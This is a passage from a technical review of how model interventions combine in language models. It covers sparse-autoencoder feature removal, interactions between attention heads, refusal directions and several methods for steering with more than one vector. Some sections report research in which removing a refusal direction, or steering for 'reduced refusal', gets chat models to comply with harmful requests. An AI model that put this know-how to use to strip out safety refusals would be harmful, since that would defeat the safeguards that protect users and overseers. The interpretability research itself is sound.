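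If the rest of the computation is affine (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), H is zero and the effects add exactly, however much u and v overlap. Otherwise, uᵀHv can be nonzero even when u and v are perpendicular. For example, let f = xy, with u a unit step along x and v a unit step along y. Starting from the origin, adding either vector alone leaves f at 0, but adding both raises it to 1.

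Gated neurons behave much like this example. Suppose an open neuron multiplies p·h by q·h, where p and q are two lists of weights. Its contribution to the interaction is

(p·u)(q·v) + (p·v)(q·u)

If u raises one factor of a product and v raises the other, the vectors reinforce each other, whatever the angle between them. Attention also multiplies activations, and normalisation is another source of interaction. These interactions can have opposite signs, so their total may be much smaller than many of the individual interactions.

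Vaidyanathan and colleagues also examined small transformers that the compiler Tracr builds from ordinary programs. Tracr stores each program variable in its own perpendicular subspace. In 99 of 129 programs, the interaction between a component and the rest of the network was zero for every input tested. In the other 30 it was sometimes non-zero, which can happen when one operation uses two variables together, for example to compare two counts. Even with perpendicular storage, effects add only if later steps don't combine the variables non-linearly.

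The formula also explains why the effects of weak interventions tend to add. As long as H stays roughly constant, halving both vectors halves their first-order effects but cuts their interaction to a quarter. The size of the interaction has to be measured for interventions large enough to be useful.

### Removing features that are already active

The most detailed measurements come from Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and token position. They subtracted some of these features' contributions from the activation and let the model continue from the result. They left everything else in the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features gave back the original activation.

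The question is how well a sum of single-feature effects predicts the output for different subsets. With two features, A and B, there are only four subsets. Suppose they give these outputs:

| Features kept | Output | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
| A only | 2 | 2.25 |
| B only | 1 | 1.25 |
| Both | 4 | 3.75 |

The additive model has a constant and one coefficient for each feature. Its best fit here misses every output by 0.25, so its mean squared error is 0.0625. The additivity residual is this error divided by the variance of the outputs, 2.19. The result is 0.029, so the additive model leaves 2.9% of the variance unexplained. A pairwise model adds a coefficient that applies only when both features are present. It fits all four outputs exactly, with coefficients of 2 for A, 1 for B and 1 for the pair.

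The residual can be small even when the interaction is substantial. Relative to having neither feature, A alone has an effect of 2 and B alone has an effect of 1, so their sum predicts 3 for both together, but the true output is 4. Yet the residual is below 3%, partly because it squares the errors and partly because the additive model can adjust its coefficients to fit the joint results. The residual is therefore a more lenient test than measuring each feature's effect alone and adding them up.

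Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 for each prompt, keeping each feature with a probability of one half. They fitted the models to 256 subsets and tested them on the other 128. The additive model has 17 coefficients and the pairwise model has 137, because 16 features form 120 pairs. With this sampling, each pair's contribution to the true residual is the square of its average interaction divided by 16 times the variance. In the example, that is 1/(16 × 2.19), or 0.029 again. If a pair's interaction changes sign depending on which other features are present, it partly cancels in this average and appears as a three-way or higher interaction instead.

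The main experiments used Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six tasks, such as copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. With extra layers and four smaller models included, the median residual was positive in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task. In control runs with an affine output, it was zero to within rounding error. Any network that is not exactly affine should produce a positive residual, so the residual's size is more informative than its sign. At the main layer chosen for each model, it ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%.

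Residuals were often much larger in earlier layers. An intervention at an early layer passes through more non-linear steps. For the factual task in Mistral, the residual fell from 27% at layer 8 to 5.5% at layer 24. The residual fell in eight of nine comparisons between early and late layers. The exception was name-copying in Llama, where it rose from 20% to 26%.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the SAE's choice of directions matters. They replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them that span the same space and have the same total, which they call a rotation. Nothing else changes, so any difference in the residual must come from how the rotation divides up the activation. The SAE's own features had lower residuals than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and task at the main layers. The gap was wide for verb agreement in Mistral (2.2% against 12.0%) but tiny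 for a number-comparison task in the same model (6.5% against 6.6%).

Part of the SAE's advantage may come from the design of the test. Suppose the output depends nonlinearly on a single feature. Keeping or removing that feature gives only two output values, and an additive model can fit any two values perfectly. After a rotation, each mixture contains some of the feature, so different subsets of mixtures contain different amounts of it, and the test counts the nonlinearity as interaction between the mixtures. The comparison shows that SAE features give a simpler description of these interventions, but not that they correspond to separate mechanisms.

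Adding pair terms to the additive model improved its predictions in all 18 combinations. Ma and colleagues measured this with rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the test subsets, which rose on average from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 random three-way terms gave worse predictions, so the improvement did not come merely from having more coefficients. The additive model already ordered subsets well enough for many purposes, but pair terms mattered more when choosing the best subset. They reduced the average loss from choosing the subset with the highest predicted output from 2.7% to 0.5% of the range of outputs.

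The results also agree with the prediction that weaker interventions interact less. When Ma and colleagues subtracted half of each unwanted contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine combinations. To second order, a small residual should fall to about a quarter of its original value, because halving the interventions divides the variance from interactions by 16 and the variance from single effects by 4.

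An SAE that reconstructs activations well does not necessarily have features whose effects add. In a comparison of six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, a prompt's residual correlated at 0.27 to 0.43 with how often the additive model predicted a change in the wrong direction. Reconstruction error correlated slightly negatively with how often it made these mistakes.

### Adding features for steering

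Additive predictions did much worse in a steering test with Llama-3.1 8B. Ma and colleagues took 16 SAE directions that other researchers had published for improving performance on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They ran 1,024 combinations of these directions on 1,400 questions, fitted models to half the combinations and tested the models on the other half.

| | Residual, additive model | Residual, pairwise model | Rank fidelity, additive | Rank fidelity, pairwise |
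|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing active features (18 combinations) | 0.015–0.082 | – | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| Adding steering directions | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.587 | 0.779 |

The additive model left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and the pairwise model left 39%. These figures are uncertain. In a smaller run with 16 directions, the additive model left 78% unexplained. Within single subjects, such as law or physics, the pairwise model left more variation unexplained on the test combinations than the additive model did in 5 of 14 cases. The best pairwise model can never be worse than the best additive one, so the fitted pairwise models must have picked up chance patterns in those subjects, which had only 100 questions each.

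Adding a feature probably has different effects from removing one. Removal takes away only what is present, so it has little effect on a weakly active feature, whereas steering usually adds the same amount on every prompt. A large addition can push the activation far outside the model's normal range, where the curvature may be different. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) found that nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside the space spanned by the differences between observed activations. This is weak evidence that steering leaves the normal range, because the paper compared at most 11 prompts at a time. Their differences span at most 10 dimensions out of thousands, so almost any vector would have lain mostly outside that space.

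Guo and colleagues also tested how well the gradient predicts the effect of changing one feature. Its predictions closely matched the effects of small steering steps, and it gave the correct sign for 91–97% of the single-feature removals that had any effect. This is good evidence that the model responds almost linearly to small changes in one feature, but it does not show that the effects of two features add up. In the example f = xy, the output is linear in x and in y separately, and the interaction appears only when both change.

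The steering test also differed from the removal test in other ways:

- **Layers.** The removal test changed one layer at a time. The steering test added each of its 16 directions at a different layer, between layers 12 and 30, so the model processed the effect of one addition before receiving the next.
- **Output.** The removal test measured scores for particular tokens, mostly as differences between two scores. The steering test measured accuracy, which depends only on the model's first choice, and an output this coarse can make additive effects look like interactions.

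If the steering directions changed accuracy only slightly, a few questions with two nearly tied answers could account for much of the variation. The two tests therefore cannot show how much of the gap comes from adding features rather than removing them. Running both tests on the same features, at the same layer and measuring the same output, would settle this.

Another experiment suggests that adding features need not cause large interactions. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) steered Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with SAE features for grammatical voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They set one feature to a chosen multiple of its maximum strength, then another, then both at once. A probe on the last layer measured the change in log-odds for each concept. The sum of the two separate changes predicted the joint change with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00.

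The prediction used separately measured effects, with no coefficients fitted to the joint results, so in this respect the test was stricter than Ma and colleagues'. But R² can also be high if one feature has a much larger effect than the other, because the joint change is then close to the larger effect alone. Each test also involved only two features. A set of k equally strong features has k single effects but k(k−1)/2 pairs, so interactions should account for a growing share of the variation as k increases. In Ma and colleagues' smaller steering run, the additive residual rose from 0.26 with 6 directions to 0.79 with 20.

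The features hardly interacted, but they were not selective, since each one also affected other concepts. Mueller and colleagues divided each feature's effect on its own concept by the sum of its effects on the other concepts. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and SAE, so on average the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. These side effects are the behavioural counterpart of interference between probes. An engineer could predict them by adding up the effects of the separate features, but could not avoid them by checking that the features don't interact.

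None of these experiments shows how features combine in the behaviours that matter most for safety. Ma and colleagues' six tasks each depend on the next token, and none involves refusal, deception or a long answer, in which an early change can affect everything that follows. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. The removal test covered only the 16 strongest features, so many weak features could still interact.

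### Components that back each other up

Removing parts of a model can produce large interactions when one part can perform another's function. In the standard example, GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads copy "Mary" to the output, and if researchers disable these heads, backup heads copy it instead.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured the model's preference for the correct name as a difference in scores, which was 2.57 in the intact model. Disabling the three main heads lowered it by only 0.28, because the backups compensated. The separate effects of disabling each of eleven main and backup heads added up to 0.67, but disabling all eleven together lowered the preference by 1.30. For a random set of the same size, the effects were approximately additive. Researchers who test randomly chosen parts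 could therefore miss the backups and conclude that effects add up.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an even stronger departure from addition on the same task. They replaced the outputs of attention heads with those from a prompt with different names. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered the preference for the correct name by about 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing the outputs of the other 118 heads lowered the preference by 1.44 when the 26 were left intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the 26 were also replaced. Because the average effect changes sign, the two groups of heads interact on any output scale.

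When Ma and colleagues removed SAE features on this type of task, the residual at their main layers was only 1.5–4.2%. They used larger models, so the comparison is loose, but where they intervened could explain much of the difference. By a late layer at the last position, the heads have finished most of their computation, and the features contain the results. Disabling heads in several layers disrupts that computation, and the outputs of later heads can change in response to the loss of earlier ones.

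### Representational independence

Several directions have similar effects on refusal, a safety-relevant behaviour. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction, computed as a difference in means, could control it. Adding the direction made chat models refuse harmless requests, and removing it (subtracting the activation's component along it) made them much less likely to refuse harmful ones.

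Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to find further directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. One of these also controlled refusal, although it was perpendicular to the difference in means. To test whether the two were independent, they removed one direction and measured how strongly the other was present in each layer. Their measure was the cosine between the other direction and the activation, averaged over 128 harmful requests.

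If r and v are perpendicular, subtracting the v component from the activation h leaves r·h unchanged at that point. But in later layers, removing either direction also reduced the presence of the other. Subtraction shortens the activation, but this cannot explain the reduction, because a shorter activation with the same r component has a larger cosine with r. The later layers must have used one direction when they wrote to the other.

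Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter criterion, called representational independence. Two directions meet it over a set of layers if removing either one doesn't change the activation's cosine with the other in any of those layers. By adding this condition to the optimisation, they found several directions that still influenced refusal, even though removing one barely changed the activation's cosine with the others.

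A failure of representational independence is not necessarily an interaction. Suppose a later layer reads the activation's component along v and adds half of it along r:

new h = h + 0.5(v·h)r

Removing v now weakens r in the later layer, even though the step is linear and the interaction is zero. Wollschläger and colleagues attributed the influence between their directions to non-linear layers, but a linear step could produce the same measurement.

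Representational independence also does not guarantee that effects add. The definition compares the intact model with the model after one removal, but omits the fourth condition of the two-by-two test, in which both directions are removed. For instance, two independent directions might each be sufficient for a refusal. Removing either one alone would then change nothing, but removing both would stop the refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of the independent directions together had a larger effect on refusal, with diminishing returns. Wollschläger and colleagues described the improvements as additive, but they compared the joint effects with one another, not with the sum of the separate effects.

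Later work suggests that different kinds of refusal share part of their mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated directions for 11 categories, including requests for help with crimes, questions too vague to answer and tasks the model cannot perform. Most pairs had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular. Yet steering with almost any of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the refusal was worded. For example, a direction for vague questions produced short expressions of confusion.

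Refusal rates close to 100% leave little room for differences between directions, so this similarity is partly a ceiling effect. But Joad and colleagues also found a common cause, a small core of SAE features that was active across the categories, alongside more specialised features that matched particular subjects or styles. Removing directions had less uniform effects than adding them. Removing the safety direction suppressed safety-related refusals but left many others, while removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals much more broadly. This pattern would arise if there were several routes to refusal, because activating any one would be enough to cause a refusal, but preventing refusals would mean blocking them all.

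Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, separated the wording of a refusal from the decision to refuse. In Gemma-2-9B, they compared the directions of two classifiers, one trained to detect harmful requests and the other to detect questions about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its instructions. The directions had a cosine of 0.25. The model already refused the questions about itself, usually by describing itself as a language model. When they added a difference-in-means vector for harmful requests, the model still mostly refused these questions, but words about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same size produced between 1.1 and 2.2.

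The reverse intervention had a much weaker effect. Adding the self-reference vector to harmful requests raised the frequency of phrases such as "language model" from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens. For any one output, the interaction between two vectors has the same value in either order, because uᵀHv equals vᵀHu. But one direction's effect on the wording associated with another can differ from the reverse effect, so an engineer has to test both.

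Khindkar and Povarova also removed groups of SAE features associated with each category. At layer 20, removing one group mainly reduced refusals in its own category. At layer 31, removing the features for harmful requests also made the model more willing to answer questions about itself. The size of this side effect is very uncertain because each category had only 10 to 20 test prompts. Still, the result suggests that two kinds of refusal can be separable at one layer and share features at a later one.

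## Steering with several vectors at once

A developer may want a chatbot to answer in German, keep its answers short and sound cheerful. If concepts add, the developer can extract a vector for each behaviour separately and inject all three together. Researchers have tried this with political opinions, languages, writing styles and personality traits. In some experiments the effects added almost exactly, and in others the vectors wiped out each other's effects.

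### Early attempts

An early test by van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, was discouraging. They extracted vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: agreeableness, opposition to immigration, short-sightedness, sycophancy and wealth-seeking. Each test question had two answers, and the score was the share of answers that matched the behaviour. Four of the vectors worked individually, but the sycophancy vector had almost no effect.

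They then merged all five into a single vector and injected it at layer 15. They tried eight versions, using the sum or the mean, with each vector at its best individual strength or at a strength of 1, and either adding or subtracting the result. Only short-sightedness shifted substantially in the intended direction. Wealth-seeking hardly moved, and opposition to immigration tended to move the wrong way. Some versions made the model give the same answer to almost every question.

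Half of these versions would have had weak effects even if effects added perfectly, because averaging five vectors cuts each dose to a fifth. Summing keeps each dose but makes the combined vector longer, 2.2 times the length of each one if the five are perpendicular and equally long. The reversed effect on immigration needs another explanation. One of the other vectors may have pushed that behaviour in the opposite direction, which would be interference rather than interaction. Testing this requires measuring how each vector alone affects the other four behaviours.

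Injecting the vectors separately, one at each layer from 11 to 15, worked better than merging them. Short-sightedness and wealth-seeking responded about as well as they had to individual steering, but the other behaviours responded weakly or erratically. At a strength of 1, the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points. Some of the improvement may have come from a wider search, because van der Weij and colleagues tested the separate vectors over a fine range of strengths but the merged vectors only at fixed strengths.

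### Language, refusal and conciseness

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, again tried steering at separate layers, this time in larger models, Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (14 and 32 billion). They extracted one vector for each of nine languages other than English, one for reduced refusal (complying with harmful requests) and one for conciseness. They first looked for the layer and strength at which each vector worked best alone. Language vectors worked best early in the network (layer 6 in the 8B Llama), and the other two nearer the middle (layer 14).

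Their score is the harmonic mean of the success rates for each target behaviour and a rating of whether the answer was relevant and coherent. One low component reduces a harmonic mean more than an ordinary mean. For example, a combination that scores 0.9 on two components and 0.3 on the third has a harmonic mean of 0.54 and an ordinary mean of 0.70. As a baseline, they asked for the same behaviours in the prompt.

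On average across languages, steering for language and reduced refusal together beat the prompting baseline in all four models. Steering for language and conciseness generally did worse than prompting, and the results varied more between languages. Steering with all three vectors beat prompting in every model, but the results varied even more.

The difference between the two pairs may reflect how well prompting works as much as how well steering works. Models readily follow an instruction to be brief, but they often refuse harmful requests even when the prompt tells them not to, so prompting is a weak baseline for reducing refusal. In the three-vector test, Kang and colleagues also compared the length of every model's answers with the length of the 8B Llama's, so a model that naturally writes less would get credit for conciseness.

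### Orthogonality as an explanation

Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are orthogonal (perpendicular). The language and reduced-refusal vectors had cosines very close to zero. The language and conciseness vectors had a slight positive overlap in late layers, especially for languages whose text the model splits into more tokens. Results from Qwen2.5-32B also give the suggestion some support, since adding the reduced-refusal vector lowered the score only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with it in late layers.

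This is weak support, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. They compared only three kinds of vector pair, all with cosines near zero. The language and conciseness vectors overlapped in late layers, but the researchers injected them in earlier ones. A small positive overlap should, if anything, help, because pushing along one direction also pushes slightly along the other. It could cause harm by pushing too far, but nobody has shown that this happened here.

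Even perpendicular vectors may not have additive effects, because later layers can make them interact. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the "Big Five" personality traits by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, who found that the trait directions depend on one another and that making them geometrically independent does not make their behavioural effects independent.

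Steering can also be predictable when vectors overlap substantially. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait. They describe the vectors as approximately orthogonal, but some pairs overlapped heavily, with cosines of 0.75 for calm and dependable, 0.64 for outgoing and careless, and 0.60 for nervous and careless. Steering towards nervousness at a strength of 2 raised the nervousness score by 84 points out of 100 and the carelessness score by 15. A developer who has measured this side effect can allow for it when combining vectors, provided that the other vectors don't change it.

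### Writing styles

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 vectors for writing preferences, such as rhetorical questions, emojis and a formal tone. The preferences came from PLUME, a benchmark in which a model writes summaries and emails to suit particular users. For each vector, they chose the layer and steering strength that expressed the preference most strongly while keeping a coherence score of at least 75 out of 100.

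They then combined pairs of vectors in several ways:

- **Orthogonalised.** Remove from one vector its component along the other, then add both at full strength.
- **Different layers.** Inject each vector at its own best layer.
- **Tuned mean.** Average the two vectors after multiplying each by its best strength.
- **Unit norm.** Scale both vectors to length 1, average them and multiply by a common strength.

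The table shows how many points of expression each trait lost on average, compared with steering for that trait alone, and how coherent the text was.

| Method | Loss, Qwen2.5-7B | Coherence | Loss, Llama-3.1-8B | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
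| Unit norm, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method reduced trait expression, and the methods that kept both vectors at full strength also produced much less coherent text. This was expected, because tuning had already pushed each vector close to the point where coherence breaks down. The methods also differ less than their names suggest, because when two traits had different best layers, the orthogonalised and tuned-mean methods both just injected each vector at its own layer.

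On the PLUME tasks, expression of the preferences kept falling as more vectors were added, up to four, and most methods ended with no expression or with text that went against the preferences. Some of this loss did not come from combining vectors, since many vectors already worked less well for summaries and emails when used alone. Subbiah and colleagues had extracted them from answers to general questions.

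The unit-norm method would express each trait less strongly as traits are added, even if effects added exactly. Its common strength was about twice the average length of the vectors at that layer. After averaging, each trait gets one average vector length when there are two traits and half of one when there are four. If the vectors are perpendicular, the combined vector also shrinks, from 1.41 average lengths with two traits to 1 with four, which would explain why coherence rose as Subbiah and colleagues added traits. They suggest retuning the strength for each number of vectors.

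### Pairs of personality traits

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) ran the widest survey of pairs in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. They steered Qwen3-8B at layer 20 with all 171 pairs of 19 traits, including sarcasm, optimism and sycophancy, using the highest strength they had tested for single traits. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100.

They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its best score under single-trait steering. In a destructive pair, both traits fell by more than 20 points. In a dominant pair, one trait stayed strong while the other weakened. They also distinguished natural traits, which the model shows without steering, from steerable ones, which appear only when a vector amplifies them.

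| Type of pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Both steerable | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 67 | 40 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that natural traits act as anchors. A simpler reading is that the model already shows a natural trait without steering, so only one of the two vectors in a mixed pair has to change its behavior. Some pairs also fail because their traits conflict, since hardly any answer can be both optimistic and sombre, or both impolite and agreeable. Zeng and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same length, so they cannot rule out that some pairs failed simply because the combined steering was too strong.

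### Expressing both behaviours is different from adding effects

Most of these experiments measure whether both behaviours appear. Neither a positive nor a negative result shows whether the effects of the vectors add.

Suppose a model scores 40 for both warmth and brevity. A warmth vector raises warmth to 80 but lowers brevity to 15, and a brevity vector does the reverse. If these effects add exactly, using both vectors gives 55 for each trait. Zeng and colleagues would call this pair destructive because each trait is 25 points below its best score, even though the vectors don't interact. Suppose instead that neither vector has a side effect, and using both gives 65 for each trait. They would call this pair constructive, but exact addition would give 80, so there is an interaction of −15 for each trait.

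Testing for addition requires measuring every behaviour in all four conditions of the two-by-two test. Kang, Subbiah and Zeng and their colleagues report how well combinations of vectors express their targets, but not how each vector affects the other's target, which the calculation also needs. Feng and colleagues ran the full test for one pair of vectors at a strength of 1.

| Vectors added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
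|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both, as observed | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Both, as addition predicts | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |

The effects add almost perfectly, including the side effect on carelessness. The small gaps are well within the noise of similar measurements in the same paper, where the 95% confidence interval for a single score was about ±1 point.

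In another experiment, Feng and colleagues kept an outgoing vector at a strength of 1 and varied the strength of a compassionate vector from −1 to 2. The extraversion score changed by at most 1.2 points, which they take as proof that the two vectors are independent. But the compassion scores seem to show an interaction. Subtracting the compassionate vector by itself lowered compassion by 19 points, from 90.8 to 71.8. With the outgoing vector also present, it lowered compassion by only 5.7 points, from 91.0 to 85.3. If the two sets of scores are comparable, the interaction is 13.3 points, and the curved scale cannot account for it. Treating the scores as probabilities and converting them to log-odds still gives a fall of 1.35 without the outgoing vector and 0.56 with it.

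The other direct tests used SAE features. Addition worked much better for the pairs that Mueller and colleagues tested than for the 16 directions that Ma and colleagues combined on MMLU-Pro.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they used different baselines. Kang and colleagues compared combined steering with prompting, while Subbiah and colleagues compared it with steering for one trait at a time. A combination can lose a quarter of each vector's effect and still work better than a prompt, so both findings could hold for the same vectors.

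Steering strength also matters. Feng and colleagues found near-perfect addition at a strength of 1, while Zeng and colleagues found many failures at 2.5, although both steered at layer 20 in Qwen models of similar size. Interactions between vectors grow faster with strength than the vectors' separate effects do, so an interaction too small to notice at 1 could be substantial at 2.5.

Adding more vectors also makes their sum longer, so normalisation leaves a smaller share for each vector and for the original activation. If the vectors and the original activation are all equally long and perpendicular, each share falls from 0.71 with one vector to 0.45 with four. Expression and coherence can therefore both fall even when the vectors do not overlap. Injecting the vectors at different layers does not avoid this, because the residual stream carries each vector forward to the layers where later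 ones are added.

Adding steering vectors at the same nominal strength gives the longer ones a larger push, so one trait can dominate. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) found that the longest of their personality vectors in Llama-3.2-3B was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7, but only 1.4 times as long at layer 14. The favoured trait also changed with the layer. Their vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.45, so each would weaken the other even if their effects added exactly.

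Finally, some behaviours are easier to combine than others. A model's output can change language without changing whether it complies with a request, but a very short answer leaves little room for similes, sympathy or expert detail. A fair comparison of methods would have to test them on the same behaviours, and the behaviours in the studies above overlap too little for that.

### Conceptors

A steering vector records the average of a set of activations but not how they vary. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, replaced it with a matrix that records both. They collected activations while a model performed a task and computed R, the matrix of average products between pairs of coordinates. The conceptor is

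C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and α is a setting called the aperture (not the steering strength). Steering then replaces the activation h with βCh, where β sets the strength. Along a principal direction in which the task's activations have a mean square of λ, the conceptor multiplies h by λ/(λ + α⁻²). It keeps directions that the task uses heavily and shrinks the others.

Conceptors can be combined by rules modelled on Boolean logic. NOT C is I − C, and C₁ OR C₂ is the conceptor obtained by adding the two R matrices. For AND, the formula is

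C₁ AND C₂ = (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

Combining two conceptors with AND keeps the directions that both tasks use. For example, if two conceptors share a principal direction and both multiply it by 0.9, AND multiplies it by 0.82. If one multiplies it by 0.9 and the other by 0.1, AND multiplies it by 0.10, whereas OR multiplies it by 0.90.

Postmus and Abreu tested AND on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using three pairs of word tasks, such as finding antonyms and translating from English to French. The combined conceptor beat the average of two steering vectors on all three pairs. On the antonym and translation pair, it also beat a vector extracted from the combined task. They searched for the best strength for each method, so the weaker steering that results from averaging cannot explain the difference.

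But conceptors were also much better at single tasks. On English-to-French translation, a conceptor reached 59% accuracy, compared with 19% for a plain vector and 34% for a vector corrected for the model's average activation. So the advantage on combined tasks may come mostly from better components rather than a better way of combining them. Conceptors also need more examples than vectors do. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, a conceptor requires storing a 67 MB matrix at each layer, although engineers can merge this matrix into the model's weights to avoid slowing the model down.

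### Learned gates and classifier gradients

MAT-Steer (Nguyen et al., 2025) gives each steering vector a gate, a learned function of the current activation. The gate can switch a vector off at tokens where it isn't needed, so fewer vectors act at once and the total change to the activation is smaller. During training, one penalty pushes the vectors toward being perpendicular and another keeps the gates mostly closed. The first penalty reduces interference between vectors, but it cannot remove an interaction that arises in later layers.

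K-Steering, which Oozeer and colleagues introduced in the same year, trains a small neural network to recognise all the target behaviours from an activation, instead of using fixed vectors. During generation, it calculates which small change to the current activation would most increase the network's scores for the desired behaviours, and moves the activation that way. Since the network is non-linear, the direction can depend on the prompt and on which behaviours are already present. This could help with concepts that the model encodes differently in different contexts. However, the best direction for changing a classifier's score may do little to change the model's behaviour, as with the ordinary probes that predicted traits but failed to steer them.

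Both methods need labelled data and new training whenever the set of behaviours changes. K-Steering also needs a forward and backward pass through its classifier at every token.

In the tests by Ghasemi and colleagues, neither MAT-Steer nor K-Steering did well on personality traits. On Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer scored 1.51 and 1.78 out of 10 in two settings where the unsteered model scored 1.42 and 1.71. K-Steering also stayed close to the unsteered scores when steering for two or three traits. Ghasemi and colleagues developed a competing method and allowed K-Steering one gradient step per token, so their results are weak evidence about what either method can achieve.

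### Rotation in a shared subspace

The competing method is ORBIT. It rotates activations instead of lengthening them, and it needs no training beyond extracting directions from positive and negative examples:

1. For each behaviour, it takes the difference in means and the main direction in which the individual differences vary around it. These two directions span a plane.
2. It combines the planes for all K behaviours into one subspace with at most 2K dimensions.
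3. At each token, it measures the activation's component along each behaviour's direction. If the component is negative, the behaviour gets a weight equal to its size. If not, the weight is zero.
4. It adds up the behaviours' directions, multiplied by these weights, to get a target direction.
5. It turns the part of the activation inside the subspace to point along the target, keeping its length, and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

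For example, suppose two behaviours have perpendicular directions and the activation has components of −3 and −4 along them, with no other component in the subspace. The weights are 3 and 4, and the part of the activation inside the subspace has length 5. After the rotation, the components are +3 and +4. The activation now points towards both behaviours, and its length is unchanged.

The table gives average scores out of 10 for Llama-3.1-8B over all combinations of five conversational tones and of five personality traits, including humour, empathy and deception.

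| Behaviours steered at once | Unsteered | Summed vectors | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tone | 3.86 | 5.80 | 4.16 | 6.14 |
| Two tones | 4.98 | 5.67 | 4.90 | 6.09 |
| Three tones | 5.16 | 5.74 | 4.88 | 5.65 |
| One personality trait | 1.40 | 2.20 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Two personality traits | 1.69 | 2.27 | 1.82 | 3.36 |
| Three personality traits | 1.86 | 2.21 | 1.85 | 3.83 |

ORBIT clearly leads for personality traits but has no lead with three tones, where no method raised the average by even one point. Accuracy on six general benchmarks mostly stayed within three percentage points of the unsteered model's, though such benchmarks would not reveal unintended changes in safety behaviour.

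ORBIT's gain over summed vectors may not come from the rotation. ORBIT intervenes twice in every layer, while the summed vectors are added at only a few layers. Rotation alone also had limited effects when the activation had only a small component in the subspace. The strongest results came from adding a further push for each behaviour, with the same weights as in step 3. That push is a sum of gated steering vectors, so the gates could account for much of the gain. A fair test would use the same gates and layers for the summed vectors.

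ORBIT addresses the problems of unequal vector lengths and an excessive total push, and it adds little computation per token. It cannot fully produce two behaviours whose directions oppose each other, and it does not address interactions in later layers. It also makes the combined effect harder to predict from tests of each vector alone, because the change to each activation depends on which behaviours that activation already expresses.

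### Vectors extracted for the combination

All the methods so far start with vectors extracted separately for each behaviour. If later computation makes one vector's effect depend on another, it may be better to extract the second with the first already in place. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) does this with Sequential Adaptive Steering, which learns each direction from activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted. The method achieved stronger personality scores than plain addition for the same loss of fluency, and removing the sequential step reduced success with several traits at once. These results do not show whether overlap or interaction caused the original problem, because learning from shifted activations could help with either. However, each vector is fitted to the ones before it, so changing an early vector means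 relearning the later ones.

A more direct solution is to extract one vector for the whole combination. That vector includes the interaction vector from the two-by-two test, which the sum of two separate vectors omits.

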